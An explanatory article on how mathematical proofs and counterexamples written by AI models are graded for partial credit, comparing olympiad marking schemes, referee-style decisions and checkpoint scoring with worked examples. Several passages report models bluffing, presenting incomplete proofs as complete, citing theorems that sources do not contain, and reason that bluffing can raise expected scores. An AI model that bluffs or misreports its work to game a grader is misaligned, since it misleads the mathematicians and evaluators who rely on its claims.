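# Partial-Credit Grading of Mathematical Proofs and Counterexamples Written by AI Models

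## Proofs, counterexamples and what a grader has to judge

Partial-credit grading of a mathematical proof means giving it a score between zero and full marks, depending on how much of the required argument it contains. Examiners have long marked students' work this way. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), each problem is worth seven points, and a contestant who partly solves it can earn some of them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied this practice to proofs written by large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The grader can be a mathematician, a second language model or, if the proof is in a formal language, a program that checks each step.

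A model's response to a mathematical statement often has two parts, a verdict of true or false and an argument for that verdict. One part can be good while the other is bad, which makes it awkward to grade the response with a single score.

### Claims, proofs and counterexamples

Most of the statements are universal claims. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) write such a claim as H(x) ⟹ P(x) in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, meaning that every x that meets the conditions H also has the property P. A proof derives P(x) from H(x) by valid steps that hold for any x. A counterexample is an object x* that meets H but lacks P, and a single one is enough to disprove the claim.

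The statement "if n² is even, then n is even" is true for all whole numbers n, and the proof is short. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is also odd, so no odd number has an even square. The statement "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n = 0, 1, 2, …" holds for the first forty values but is false, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

Someone grading a counterexample x* must check that it satisfies H and that it lacks P. For n = 40, both checks take seconds. Sinha and colleagues worked with programming contests because a computer can do both checks there. The claim is that a given program solves the contest problem, and the counterexample is an input on which it fails. A script checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, and the computer then compares the program's output with that of a correct program. In research mathematics, either check may need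 its own proof.

A single example can prove an existence claim, but refuting the claim requires proving a universal statement. For example, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the false claim that some finite nonabelian group of odd order has a commuting probability (the chance that two random elements commute) of 1/17. Refuting it requires a proof that no such group exists.

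### Which tasks have a verdict

A model's verdict is the side it takes (true or false, yes or no). Only some tasks have a verdict to score.

If a task asks for a proof, its wording already reveals that the statement is true, so the grader has only the argument to judge. The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is of this type. Tasks that ask for a counterexample similarly reveal that the statement is false. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) has 1,058 of these, originally from four classic textbooks of counterexamples, and the model has to find an object that disproves each statement.

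A statement that a model is asked to prove may be false. In the BrokenArXiv test, Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to "try to prove" claims that recent papers contradict. A model that objects is giving a verdict that the prompt didn't request. The researchers avoided the wording "prove or disprove" because the plain request shows how often a model bluffs.

"Prove or refute" tasks ask for a verdict. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT models 200 conjectures from recent preprints. In the first round, the model had to open its response with "proof", "counterexample" or "unresolved". Under the instructions, an honest "unresolved" was far better than a claimed solution with a gap. Over three rounds, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Most of the 200 conjectures have no answer key, so the argument is the only evidence that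 the verdict is right.

A similar task is to answer a yes/no question and justify the answer. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) covers questions about whether two computer programs are equivalent. Models decided correctly on 906 of 1,000 tasks, but their success at constructing the proofs varied far more. Random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes/no questions right, which matters when interpreting any figure like this.

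Finally, some questions ask for an answer such as a number, a formula or a set. These have no verdict, but the answer plays much the same role because a grader can compare it with a key without reading the argument. Results about final answers are therefore also relevant to verdicts, although a number is usually harder to guess than a yes or a no. Many olympiad problems are hybrids of the form "determine all integers such that …", where the contestant must give both the answer and a proof.

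### Three meanings of "direction"

People who grade proofs use the word "direction" for several things. A model that "got the direction right" may have correctly called a false statement false. The phrase can also mean that a proof starts with a promising plan, such as induction on the number of vertices of a graph, whether or not the proof succeeds. Mathematicians also call each of the two implications in "A if and only if B" a direction.

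The last use appears in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), a study of people who translate proofs into computer-checkable form. One grader failed a submission, noting that it contained "only one direction". The participant had shown that 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15) implies that x has the form 5n + 2, but had left out the converse, that every x of this form is a solution. The complaint is about the missing half of the proof, not about whether a statement is true or false.

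From here on, "direction" refers only to the verdict, "strategy" to the high-level plan of a proof, and "halves" to the two implications in an "if and only if" statement.

### When the verdict and the argument come apart

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTER*, constructed a small example of a correct conclusion with a worthless argument. The task is to prove the earlier claim about even squares. The response checks that 2² = 4, 4² = 16 and 6² = 36, and concludes that these examples show the claim. The calculations and the claim are true, but the expert gave the response 0 because examples cannot prove a statement about all integers. An automated grader gave it full marks because its criteria required only several correct examples and the correct conclusion.

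The opposite case is easy to build from n² + n + 41. Suppose a model says the statement is true. It correctly proves, by checking the possible remainders of n, that no value of the formula is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and then concludes that every value is prime. The verdict is wrong, but the lemmas (auxiliary results) are right, and they would be of some use in finding the counterexample because they narrow down the possible factors.

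Something similar happened when Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts grade language models on the 2025 USAMO. Problem 5 is to find all positive integers k with a certain property. QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers have it, but then got confused about a restriction that is not in the problem and gave only 2 as its final answer. It averaged 0.0 out of 7 on the problem over four attempts. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that check for one boxed answer at the end of every solution.

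### Errors and gaps

An error is a false step, while a gap is a step that may well be true but that the submission does not justify. Concluding that a number is prime because none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides it is an error, since none of them divides 1681, which is 41². Stating that the square of an odd number is odd, without the line of algebra that proves it, is a very small gap.

The size of a flaw matters more than whether it is an error or a gap. An arithmetic slip can leave the rest of a proof intact, while a gap can leave the whole problem unsolved, as with the three even squares. Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini, one of the better models of early 2025, frequently skipped essential steps by calling them trivial.

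Instructions to graders and solvers differ in how they treat gaps in a proof. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the grader to accept small gaps that anyone could fill, and to reject a proof only for a specific flaw that cannot be fixed. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) puts the burden on the solver, warning the model that the judge will assume it cannot explain any step it leaves unexplained, and will lower the grade. The same proof could pass under the first set of instructions and lose marks under the second. *PACE* (2026) grades proofs from 0 to 7 according to what is missing. A proof gets 5 or 6 if its core result holds and its gaps are local and repairable, and 3 or 4 if it lacks an essential part.

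### Who uses the scores

Grading is most familiar as a way to compare models, and partial credit matters most for this when the problems are hard. In the USAMO study, the seven weaker models produced 168 solutions, and only one earned full marks. A pass/fail count would have put nearly all of those models at zero. Even with partial credit, six problems were enough for the statistical test to separate the top four models from the rest, but it showed almost nothing about the order within either group.

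Scores can also be used to choose among several attempts at the same problem. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had a model write sixteen proofs per problem and an automated grader pick one. When the grader could only mark proofs correct or incorrect, the chosen proofs averaged 2.48 points out of 7 by expert marking. A grader that scored from 0 to 7 raised this to 4.14, and choosing by the experts' own scores would have reached 4.62. One plausible reason is that a pass/fail grader that rejects all sixteen proofs can't identify the one that is nearly finished.

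In training, the model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution's score becomes its reward, and the training procedure makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues compute the score from a list of weighted yes/no criteria, dividing the total weight of the criteria the solution meets by the total weight of all the criteria. In one of their training runs, the problem was to find the integer closest to a certain sum of 96 terms. The model replaced the sum with an integral, got about 7.875 and answered 8, which is correct, but it never showed that the approximation was accurate enough to exclude 7 or 9. The solution failed all four criteria and received a reward of zero, whereas a check of only the final answer would have given it full reward.

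A score of zero seems harsh for a sensible estimate that lacks an error bound. The estimate got zero because every criterion required both a piece of the method and rigour, so it could earn no credit for the method alone. Choices like this affect training, since a model will learn to produce whatever the grading rule rewards too generously.

Mathematicians want to know what they can trust. The models' own claims were little help in the 2025 study, because they almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Automated review helps somewhat. In the conjecture experiment, 84% of the proposed solutions passed a check by a fresh copy of the model that had written them, but Jenne and colleagues warn against reading this as a rate of solved open problems, because the two copies may make the same mistakes. Human experts instead judged the solutions from *RMA*, a system for research mathematics.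 Under the instructions in *RMA* (2026), an expert may pass a solution that needs at most minor revisions, such as a local clarification or a corrected citation, and should report uncertainty rather than guess.

A mathematician can't cite a proof that earns five points out of seven, but may still be able to build on it. Of the 11 proofs that the GPT models proposed in the third round of the conjecture experiment, 7 used unfinished attempts from earlier rounds. It was hard to tell in advance which attempts would be useful, since neither the length of an attempt nor the number of results it claimed to prove predicted success in the next round.

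### Why the final answer was not enough

Until 2025, the prominent tests of mathematical ability in language models mostly compared a final answer with a key. This method is cheap and now very accurate. On the final-answer questions of Dekoninck and colleagues, a language model that does the comparison agrees with the true label 99.65% of the time. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that such a test can give full credit to incorrect reasoning. That makes it a poor fit for mathematics, which has valued proof over assertion since Euclid.

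Two studies from the spring of 2025 found that models were much better at reaching final answers than at writing proofs. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had evaluators read model solutions to problems from the IMO shortlists. On the problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek's model answered 63.2% correctly, but none of those answers came with a correct solution. o3-mini answered 48.3% correctly, and 14.3% of those answers came with a correct solution. Petrov and colleagues found that most models scored below 5% on the USAMO, at a time when the leading ones matched top human contestants in competitions with numerical answers.

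Models have improved enormously since then, so those percentages are out of date. The improvement also created a second reason to grade proofs, because models now score too high on final-answer tests for the tests to measure much further progress. Dekoninck and colleagues have retired their competition problems, partly because models had saturated them and partly over worries that the problems had leaked into training data. Even on research-level questions from October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer 90.4% of the time.

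Proofs still show differences between models, but reading them is slow. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on roughly 1,300 university-level proofs, or about 45 minutes each.

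## How points are given to an incomplete proof

Suppose a model has to prove that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n. It factors the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1) and points out that one of any two consecutive integers is even, which proves divisibility by 2. For divisibility by 3, it checks only n = 1 to 5, where the values are 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. It then concludes that 6 always divides n³ − n.

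The statement is true, and roughly half of the proof is there. The other half is easy to supply, since one of any three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3. The model could also have turned its check of n = 1, 2 and 3 into a proof by adding one sentence, explaining that whether 3 divides n³ − n depends only on the remainder of n on division by 3, and that these three values cover all the remainders.

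Depending on the scale, this attempt can earn three points out of seven, one point, no points or a pass.

### Marking schemes on the seven-point scale

Olympiad graders usually work from a marking scheme, which lists what earns points on a given problem, what earns none and what loses them. Ma and colleagues needed such schemes for ProofBench, their collection of 435 model-written solutions to 145 problems from six competitions, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution per problem. The schemes' layout follows advice from Evan Chen, who has written marking schemes for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad (USEMO).

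The main part of a scheme is a list of checkpoints, the steps that earn points. For n³ − n, it might give 1 point for the factorisation, 2 for divisibility by 2, 3 for divisibility by 3, and 1 for combining the two, which works because 2 and 3 have no common factor. The attempt above earns the first 3 points. The last point is debatable because the model combines two facts but has proved only one of them. A strict grader would give 3 points in total, and a lenient one might give 4.

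A scheme also lists zero-credit items, which look like progress but earn no points. Checking particular values of n would be one here. For mistakes, graders either deduct a fixed 1 or 2 points or cap the score, for example at "at most 5 out of 7". They apply only the largest deduction, so that they don't penalize one mistake several times. A proof loses no points for slips in notation or arithmetic unless they break the argument.

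The scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO is a real example. The problem is about a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every divisor of P of a certain lower degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and the task is to prove that P has a root that is not a real number. The reference solution has four steps:

1. Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 (1 point).
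2. Leave out one root at a time, which gives n polynomials. Each has a zero among its n − 2 inner coefficients, so two of them have a zero in the same position (2 points).
3. Deduce that the polynomial without either of those two roots has two zero coefficients in a row (2 points).
4. Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots (2 points, or 1 for a partial proof).

A submission that stops after step 2 gets 3 points. One that completes the first three steps and partly proves the fourth should get 6, but the deductions cap the score at 5 if the proof of step 4 is flawed. The score then depends on whether the grader calls the proof of step 4 partial or flawed.

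In a grading scheme, the points for each item can be added together, or a group of items can have a maximum total. If two items fill the same logical gap, the grader awards points only for the one worth more. At least 4 of the 7 points must go to the main idea and the critical steps, so routine work alone cannot earn a high score.

### How ProofBench made its schemes

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the problems and their reference solutions. Ma and colleagues chose this setup after two experts had rated sample schemes from 0 to 3, where 3 means on a par with an expert's work. In the first round, with 18 problems, the experts preferred Gemini's schemes to o3's. In the second, with 36 problems, showing the model some of Chen's schemes as examples didn't help, and both experts slightly preferred the schemes written without them. Both also gave a 2 or a 3 to 35 of 36 schemes from this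 round. In the final data set, the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality, leaving about 20 problems with weaker schemes.

The experts' most serious criticism was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. In the n³ − n problem, for example, "the product of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 6" is a true and relevant lemma, but after the factorisation it is exactly what the model has to prove. Stating it without proof assumes the conclusion and should not earn a point.

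The experts also complained that the model-written schemes tied partial credit to the steps of the official solution. On one 2024 USEMO problem, a contestant who proved a weaker bound in some other way could get no points under these schemes, while Chen's own scheme gave credit according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved. The experts suggested adding lines that give, say, 2 points for a specific weaker bound. This seems right to me in principle, but someone has to think of the weaker bounds in advance.

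The experts also objected to adding up points, because they found that contest schemes tend not to work that way. One of Chen's schemes is for a problem about whether infinitely many integers contain the digits 2023 in every base from 4 to 10,000. Showing that one such integer would imply infinitely many is worth 1 point. A serious attempt at induction that fails at the main difficulty is also worth 1, or 2 if it contains a particular idea for making the bases compatible. The scheme does not add these points together, so a contestant who has not essentially solved the problem gets at most 2. On the USAMO problem above, a contestant can get 5 points without proving the last step.

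Ma and colleagues used the feedback to revise their instructions, so the final schemes may have fewer of these faults. They also told the five experts who graded the solutions to use the schemes as a guide, not a checklist. If two graders differed by more than a point, they had to agree on one of four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7). The step from 3 to 4 therefore matters more than the step from 2 to 3. The one debatable point in the n³ − n attempt determines whether it counts as partial progress or nearly complete.

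### Scales with fewer values

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Its basic guideline has only four scores: 7 for a correct solution, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect one with some relevant results, and 0. The gap between 1 and 6 reflects olympiad practice, where the great majority of solutions either essentially solve the problem and get 5 to 7 points, or don't and get 0 to 2. Human graders may give any whole number from 0 to 7, but the automatic grader must choose one of the four scores.

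The instructions to the automatic grader leave little room for scores between 1 and 6. To get 6 points, a solution needs a sound core argument and cannot be missing the proof of a major component. To get 1 point, it needs substantial progress of a kind explicitly mentioned in the guidelines for that problem. Divisibility by 3 is clearly a major component of the n³ − n problem, so the attempt cannot get 6. It gets 1 if the guidelines mention the proof of divisibility by 2, and otherwise 0.

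The coarse scale loses little accuracy on average. Luong and colleagues calculate that a perfect grader limited to these four scores would have an average error of 3.9% on their set of 1,000 human-graded proofs. The error can be much larger for a single proof. To compare the two scales, they convert human scores of 1 to 3 ("partial") to 1 and scores of 4 to 6 ("almost") to 6, so two proofs that a human scored 3 and 4 end up five points apart.

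The simplest scale marks a proof as either correct or incorrect. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges labeled 5,062 model-written proofs this way. A proof counts as correct if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 points, so it can contain a couple of slips that cost one point each. The instructions list examples of such slips, including an easily fixed computational mistake, an edge case that is easy to settle, and a skipped step that follows without much work.

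The judges had to be stricter about other omissions. A proof is incorrect if it calls a step trivial when the step is not immediately obvious, or if it leaves out heavy algebra, even when it describes the method. The models were instructed not to skip steps, so the judges had to assume that a model that skipped a step could not fill it in. A proof also fails if it generalises from a pattern without proving the relevant properties. The n³ − n attempt does this, so it gets 0.

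The Open Proof Corpus's pass threshold of 5 only makes sense if a 5 means a complete proof with two slips. Under the additive USAMO scheme, a 5 can also mean a proof without its final lemma. Although ProofBench uses the same seven-point scale, applying the Open Proof Corpus threshold to its scores would pass that proof, which judges following the rest of the Corpus's instructions would surely fail.

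### Scoring progress on open questions

An open research question has no reference solution for a grader to divide into checkpoints. *PACE* nevertheless adapts ProofBench's 0–7 scale to six open questions, mostly about optimisation algorithms. The reviewer identifies the strongest result the submission establishes, the conditions that result requires and the main remaining gap. The score depends on how far the result answers the original question, regardless of the approach.

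One of the questions is how slowly BFGS, a standard method for finding the minimum of a function, can converge in the worst case, as measured by its order of convergence. A lower order means slower progress near the solution. One submission proved that the order is always at least 1 but did not show that it can equal 1. The human and the model reviewer each gave it 4 points. The PACE agent's own submission also constructed a case with order exactly 1, which settled the question, and got 7.

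At the low end, the scale gives points for work that would probably get zero under an olympiad scheme. On a question about algorithms that run on changing networks, two submissions got 2 points for a convergence rate that was already known. Another got 1 point for identifying problems in how existing results compare, although it proved no partial theorem. It may be useful to separate submissions that show an understanding of an open problem from those that don't, but a 2 on this scale doesn't indicate a new result.

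### Grading by how easily a proof can be repaired

Journal referees recommend accepting, revising or rejecting a paper instead of giving it points. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) graded AI-written proofs in much the same way. They collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but not yet published. They gave these to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three systems that academic teams had built around public models. One system produced nothing on one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions.

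Thirty referees, three per problem, graded the solutions in June 2026. Two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors combined their reports into one decision. The team planned a third batch, with a similar process, for August to October 2026.

| Decision | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
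| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy, which takes significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two categories count as a pass. Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors answered that, when a solution has an error or a gap, the revisions are minor if the referee is so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix the problem that nobody would need to review the correction.

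By this test, the n³ − n attempt needs only minor revisions, because any mathematician could add the missing sentence and no referee would ask to see it. So the attempt passes, although it proves less than half of what the seven-point scheme requires and fails on the two-valued scale. The referees' test measures how hard it would be to complete the proof, while a checkpoint scheme measures how much the submission has already proved. Completing the proof may be very easy for an expert even when the submission lacks a major part of the argument.

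The test came up in milder forms in the actual grading. In one solution to a geometry problem, a referee found a step unclear, but it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. Abouzaid and colleagues classified the solution as needing minor revisions.

They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Another solution to the same geometry problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, in parts line by line, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately, but here it passed. "Minor revisions" therefore covers both correct mathematics with bad scholarship and mathematics with a small gap. The published results show which of the two the referee meant.

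Only three solutions fell into the "major revisions" category, so the middle of this scale is nearly empty, much like the middle of the olympiad scale. The category is also broad. For one of the three, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix all the issues.

### Three borderline decisions

Abouzaid and colleagues label a solution by its problem and system, so 8A is system A's solution to Problem 8. The problem is to determine whether a certain symmetry of a matroid, a structure that generalises linear independence, extends to a larger space built from it. At the decisive point, 8A relies on a statement that it cites as known, but one of its two sources proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They found some ideas but became convinced that a proof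 would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution, and the final decision was to reject it.

Solution 10C, on a problem about von Neumann algebras (certain algebras of operators), has a similar flaw. It does not prove its main technical result but cites a paper without explaining how to apply it. One referee placed the solution between major revisions and rejection, but all three recommended major revisions, one of them because the rest of the strategy was coherent.

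The outcomes may differ because the referees were surer that 10C could be repaired. A referee of 10C wrote that the approach works, although it needs significant additional arguments. Nobody could say that with certainty about 8A. If this explanation is right, the grade depends partly on what the referees know, and another panel that knew how to prove the missing fact might have moved 8A up a category. A checkpoint scheme would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide beforehand how many points a correct construction earns without the proof that it works.

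Solution 3A passed with only a partial answer. Problem 3 is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted sums of random zeros and ones always holds. The mathematicians who contributed the problem don't know the full answer. They can prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspect it might hold up to 1/3. They think proving this may be as hard as proving a conjecture open for almost 40 years. Solution 3A shows that the inequality can fail for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proves the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6.

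Solution 3A leaves most values of p below 1/3 open and misses the link to the old conjecture, which would have given it the contributors' result as well. All three referees still recommended minor revisions because the mathematics was correct and the 2/k family appeared to be new. Solution 3B also proves that the inequality fails for the larger values of p, but its argument for the remaining values uses a lemma to which the referees found a counterexample. Abouzaid and colleagues rejected 3B. Grading by checkpoints would have given it some credit for the part it shares with 3A.

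### When one step depends on another

A gap matters more if later steps rely on it. *RMA* uses this to decide which gaps in a draft its AI system should repair first. A gap at the top level, P0, invalidates the main conclusion or leaves a crucial claim unsupported. P1 gaps block a necessary lemma or a branch of the proof, P2 gaps are local omissions that no necessary step depends on, and P3 covers notation and presentation. Within a level, the system starts with the gap that the most unresolved later claims depend on.

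This ranking does not depend on how easy a gap is to fix. In the n³ − n attempt, the missing proof of divisibility by 3 would rank at one of the two highest levels, even though it counts as a minor revision under First Proof's test. Both judgements are reasonable, because an author deciding what to repair first needs to know what the gap would invalidate, while a referee wants to know whether to read the paper again.

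Dependencies between steps also complicate adding up points. Under ProofBench's instructions, checkpoints should be logically independent, so that a submission can fail one and still earn the next. This works for the USAMO problem, where step 3 is a valid deduction whether or not the submission has proved step 2. But in a long research proof, a submission could earn many points for correct deductions from a false lemma.

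For tasks where the proof is known, *PACE* therefore adjusts the points for dependencies. It covers 51 published results with 331 checkpoints in total, and the checkpoint weights for each task add up to 100. A language model grades the claims behind each checkpoint from 0 to 4. If a checkpoint relies on another one that the submission has not established, the scoring program restricts its credit. The score of a submission is

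max(0, Σ aⱼ − Σ dₗ),

where aⱼ is the weighted credit for checkpoint j after this adjustment and dₗ is the deduction for an additional gap l.

Complete proofs are counted separately, and that count can rank methods differently than the partial-credit score does. QED, a system in which several AI agents plan, write and check a proof, scored 62.2 out of 100 and completed 9 of the 51 proofs. Prompting the model to check its own work scored slightly less, 60.9, but produced 14 complete proofs. QED was better at making partial progress, but the simpler method is the better choice for someone who only wants complete proofs.

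When a proof depends on a single unproved step, its value depends on how hard that step is. Solution 3C in First Proof reduces the inequality for p up to 1/3 to two lemmas, and the reduction appears to be correct. But the sources it cites contain neither lemma, and even a slightly weaker version of the first would settle a form of another open conjecture, so the reduction removes none of the difficulty. Solution 4C goes further and cites an earlier paper for a theorem that is essentially the statement it has to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues rejected both solutions.

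In *PACE*, a result that depends on an extra assumption completes a task only if the original request allows conditional results or the submission shows that the assumption holds. One of the open questions allowed a precise conditional result. The submission that supplied one got 7 points from the model reviewer and 6 from the human, who took off a point for a local gap in the exposition.

### Other routes to the result

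A marking scheme fits best when the submission follows the solution the scheme was written for. When a problem has several known routes, the instructions for ProofBench give each route its own chain of checkpoints. The grader scores each chain separately and takes the highest total, because partial progress on two routes doesn't add up to a complete proof. A step that is useful on more than one route counts once.

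Ma and colleagues tell the grader to match each step of an unexpected proof to the checkpoint that plays the same logical role. This is easy for n³ − n. A proof by induction doesn't factorise n³ − n, but it has to show that the difference between consecutive values, 3n(n + 1), is a multiple of 6. The factor of 3 is visible, and n(n + 1) is even because either n or n + 1 is even. The grader can match these two facts to the checkpoints for divisibility by 3 and by 2. If the induction is complete, it gets 7 points, and the grader should not deduct any for the missing factorisation.

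Partial credit is harder to match, since the value of an unfinished argument depends on the proof it was leading to. IMO-ProofBench mostly avoids this problem by giving the one point for partial progress only when its guidelines list that progress. Luong and colleagues defend this by arguing that the usual one or two approaches cover nearly all solutions, and that a solution rarely falls completely outside the grading scheme.

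In one rare case, a model found a new solution to a geometry problem, but its key lemma omitted the condition that a certain segment has a fixed slope. The lemma is false as stated, but it is easy to prove with the condition, and the rest of the solution is complete. A human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, while the automatic grader marked all of it wrong. The human evidently considered how easily the lemma could be repaired, even though the scale officially measures correctness. So the two kinds of scale differ less in practice than their definitions suggest, at least when the repair is small.

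First Proof has no checkpoints, so its referees don't have to match a proof against a list of steps. The best solution to its problem about a randomly driven differential equation takes a different route from the human proof and establishes a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. However, Abouzaid and colleagues needed referees who could judge an unfamiliar argument without such a list.

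*PACE* tries to combine the benefits of both. Its checkpoints accept equivalent formulations and certain alternative derivations. The separate count of complete proofs also includes proofs that bypass the checkpoints, so a submission can in principle prove the theorem and still score below 100 points.

### Admitting that a proof is incomplete

Solution 4A in First Proof makes progress beyond the existing literature and clearly states that it does not prove the main result. Abouzaid and colleagues rejected it because it reduces the problem to a complicated inequality that the referees saw no reason to think was true or easier to prove than the original problem. Their scale has no category for a useful partial result on a problem with a known full solution. On a seven-point scale, 4A might well have earned a few points, since it contains some of the ideas in the human proof.

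Honesty also made no difference on Problem 5. Solution 5D is openly partial, and 5B states that it leaves the decisive conditions unproved. Solution 5C is presented as a complete proof but misquotes a theorem at the key point. All three ended up in the same category, although 5C is clearly the worst for a reader, because a non-expert would struggle to notice that the proof is incomplete.

AI systems could report partial results properly without much difficulty. When the system in *RMA* cannot prove the full claim, it records the strongest complete result it has and explicitly leaves the rest open. ProofBench tells models in its prompt that admitting uncertainty is much better than making incorrect claims, but its instructions for writing marking schemes include no reward for admitting uncertainty.

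Without such a reward, bluffing can raise the expected score. Suppose an honest partial proof gets 3 points, and the same proof with a bluffed ending gets 7 if the grader misses the bluff and 3 if the grader catches it. The bluff can then only help the score. If graders deduct one point for a bluff they catch, the honest proof has the higher expected score only when they miss fewer than one bluff in five. On a two-valued scale, the honest proof gets 0 anyway, so bluffing can't lower the score.

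## How a flawed counterexample is scored

A marking scheme can divide the points for a proof among its steps. This is harder for a counterexample, because a single object either refutes a universal claim or doesn't. Many responses are still partly successful, such as a suitable object given without verification, or a good construction invalidated by an arithmetic error.

### Three checks and five ways to fail

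A counterexample x\* must pass the two checks described earlier: it meets every hypothesis of the claim, and the conclusion is false for it. The third check is whether the response shows both facts. A response can fail this check even if its counterexample is valid.

The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n ≥ 0 is false, but an attempt to refute it can fail in at least five ways.

| Failure | Response | What is wrong |
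|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis is broken | n = −41 gives 1681 = 41² | The claim is only about n ≥ 0 |
| The property holds after all | n = 39 gives 1601 | 1601 is prime |
| The object does not exist | Take an n for which 3 divides the value | 3 never divides the value |
| The verification is missing | n = 41 gives 1763 | There is no factorisation |
| A different statement is refuted | n = 16 gives 289 = 17² | The response misread 41 as 17; the correct value, 313, is prime |

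In research, a broken hypothesis can be hard to notice. Count Ex Machina, a project started by Suvrit Sra of the Technical University of Munich, collects counterexamples found with AI. Its *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) mentions an alleged case of a broken hypothesis, in a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which is about recovering certain infinite groups from algebras built out of them. The AI system had silently used a group with an infinite centre, which the conjecture excludes.

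One of the project's own counterexamples passes all three checks. In 2017, Sra conjectured that a certain alternating sum of matrix inverses is positive definite whenever the input matrices are. The counterexample uses six 3 × 3 matrices, each formed by adding 1/100 of the identity matrix to a rank-one matrix. The rank-one matrices alone wouldn't satisfy the hypothesis because they aren't positive definite. An exact calculation over all 63 nonempty subsets of the six matrices shows that, for a particular vector v, the sum Q gives a value of vᵀQv between −96 and −95. If Q were positive definite, this value would be positive.

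### Four answers about n² + n + 41

The response "n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41²" deserves full marks. The hypothesis obviously holds, and anyone can check the multiplication.

Suppose a response correctly says that n² + n + 41 is not prime for every integer n ≥ 0, but gives n = 39 as the counterexample and calls 1601 composite. The example earns no credit for being next to 40, which is a valid counterexample. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so 39 is no better than 3. The reasoning may still deserve credit. Writing the formula as n(n + 1) + 41 shows that 41 divides the value whenever it divides n or n + 1. A response that points this out but writes 39 instead of 40 has found why the claim fails, and correcting one number would complete it. It could reasonably get 5 points out of 7.

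The third response gives n = 41 and says that 1763 is composite, without factorising it. This is true, since 1763 = 41 × 43, and the grader can find the factors in a minute. Taking off one point seems enough if the response gives some reason for choosing 41. Without one, the answer may be a guess. The formula gives a composite number for 14 of the first hundred values of n, so a random guess below 100 would be right about one time in seven.

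Sinha and colleagues had the same problem with their contest programs. They had a language model write a generator of random test inputs without showing it the faulty program. The random inputs included a counterexample for 58 of 403 programs, also about one in seven, and they removed those programs from the test.

The last response gives no specific value of n. It argues that f(41k) is divisible by 41, where f(n) = n² + n + 41. Since f(41k) = 41(41k² + k + 1) and both factors are greater than 1 for k ≥ 1, the claim fails infinitely often. This argument deserves full marks, and a grader who insists on a specific number can set k = 1. Divisibility by 41 alone doesn't prove that f(41k) is composite, because k = 0 gives 41, which is prime. Omitting the condition k ≥ 1 is therefore a tiny gap, and a grader should deduct at most one point for it.

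The deduction for missing verification should depend on how hard the verification is. One of Count Ex Machina's counterexamples is a 21 × 21 matrix for which a ratio claimed to be at most 1 exceeds 1 by about 0.0000006. The project supplies a calculation with guaranteed bounds on the rounding error. A response that gave only the matrix would omit much of the work.

### Whether a near miss deserves points

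Meeting the hypotheses deserves credit only when it is difficult. For n² + n + 41, every whole number from 0 upwards passes the first check. If each of the first two checks earned some points, the answer n = 3 would get points for meeting the hypothesis, although it contributes nothing.

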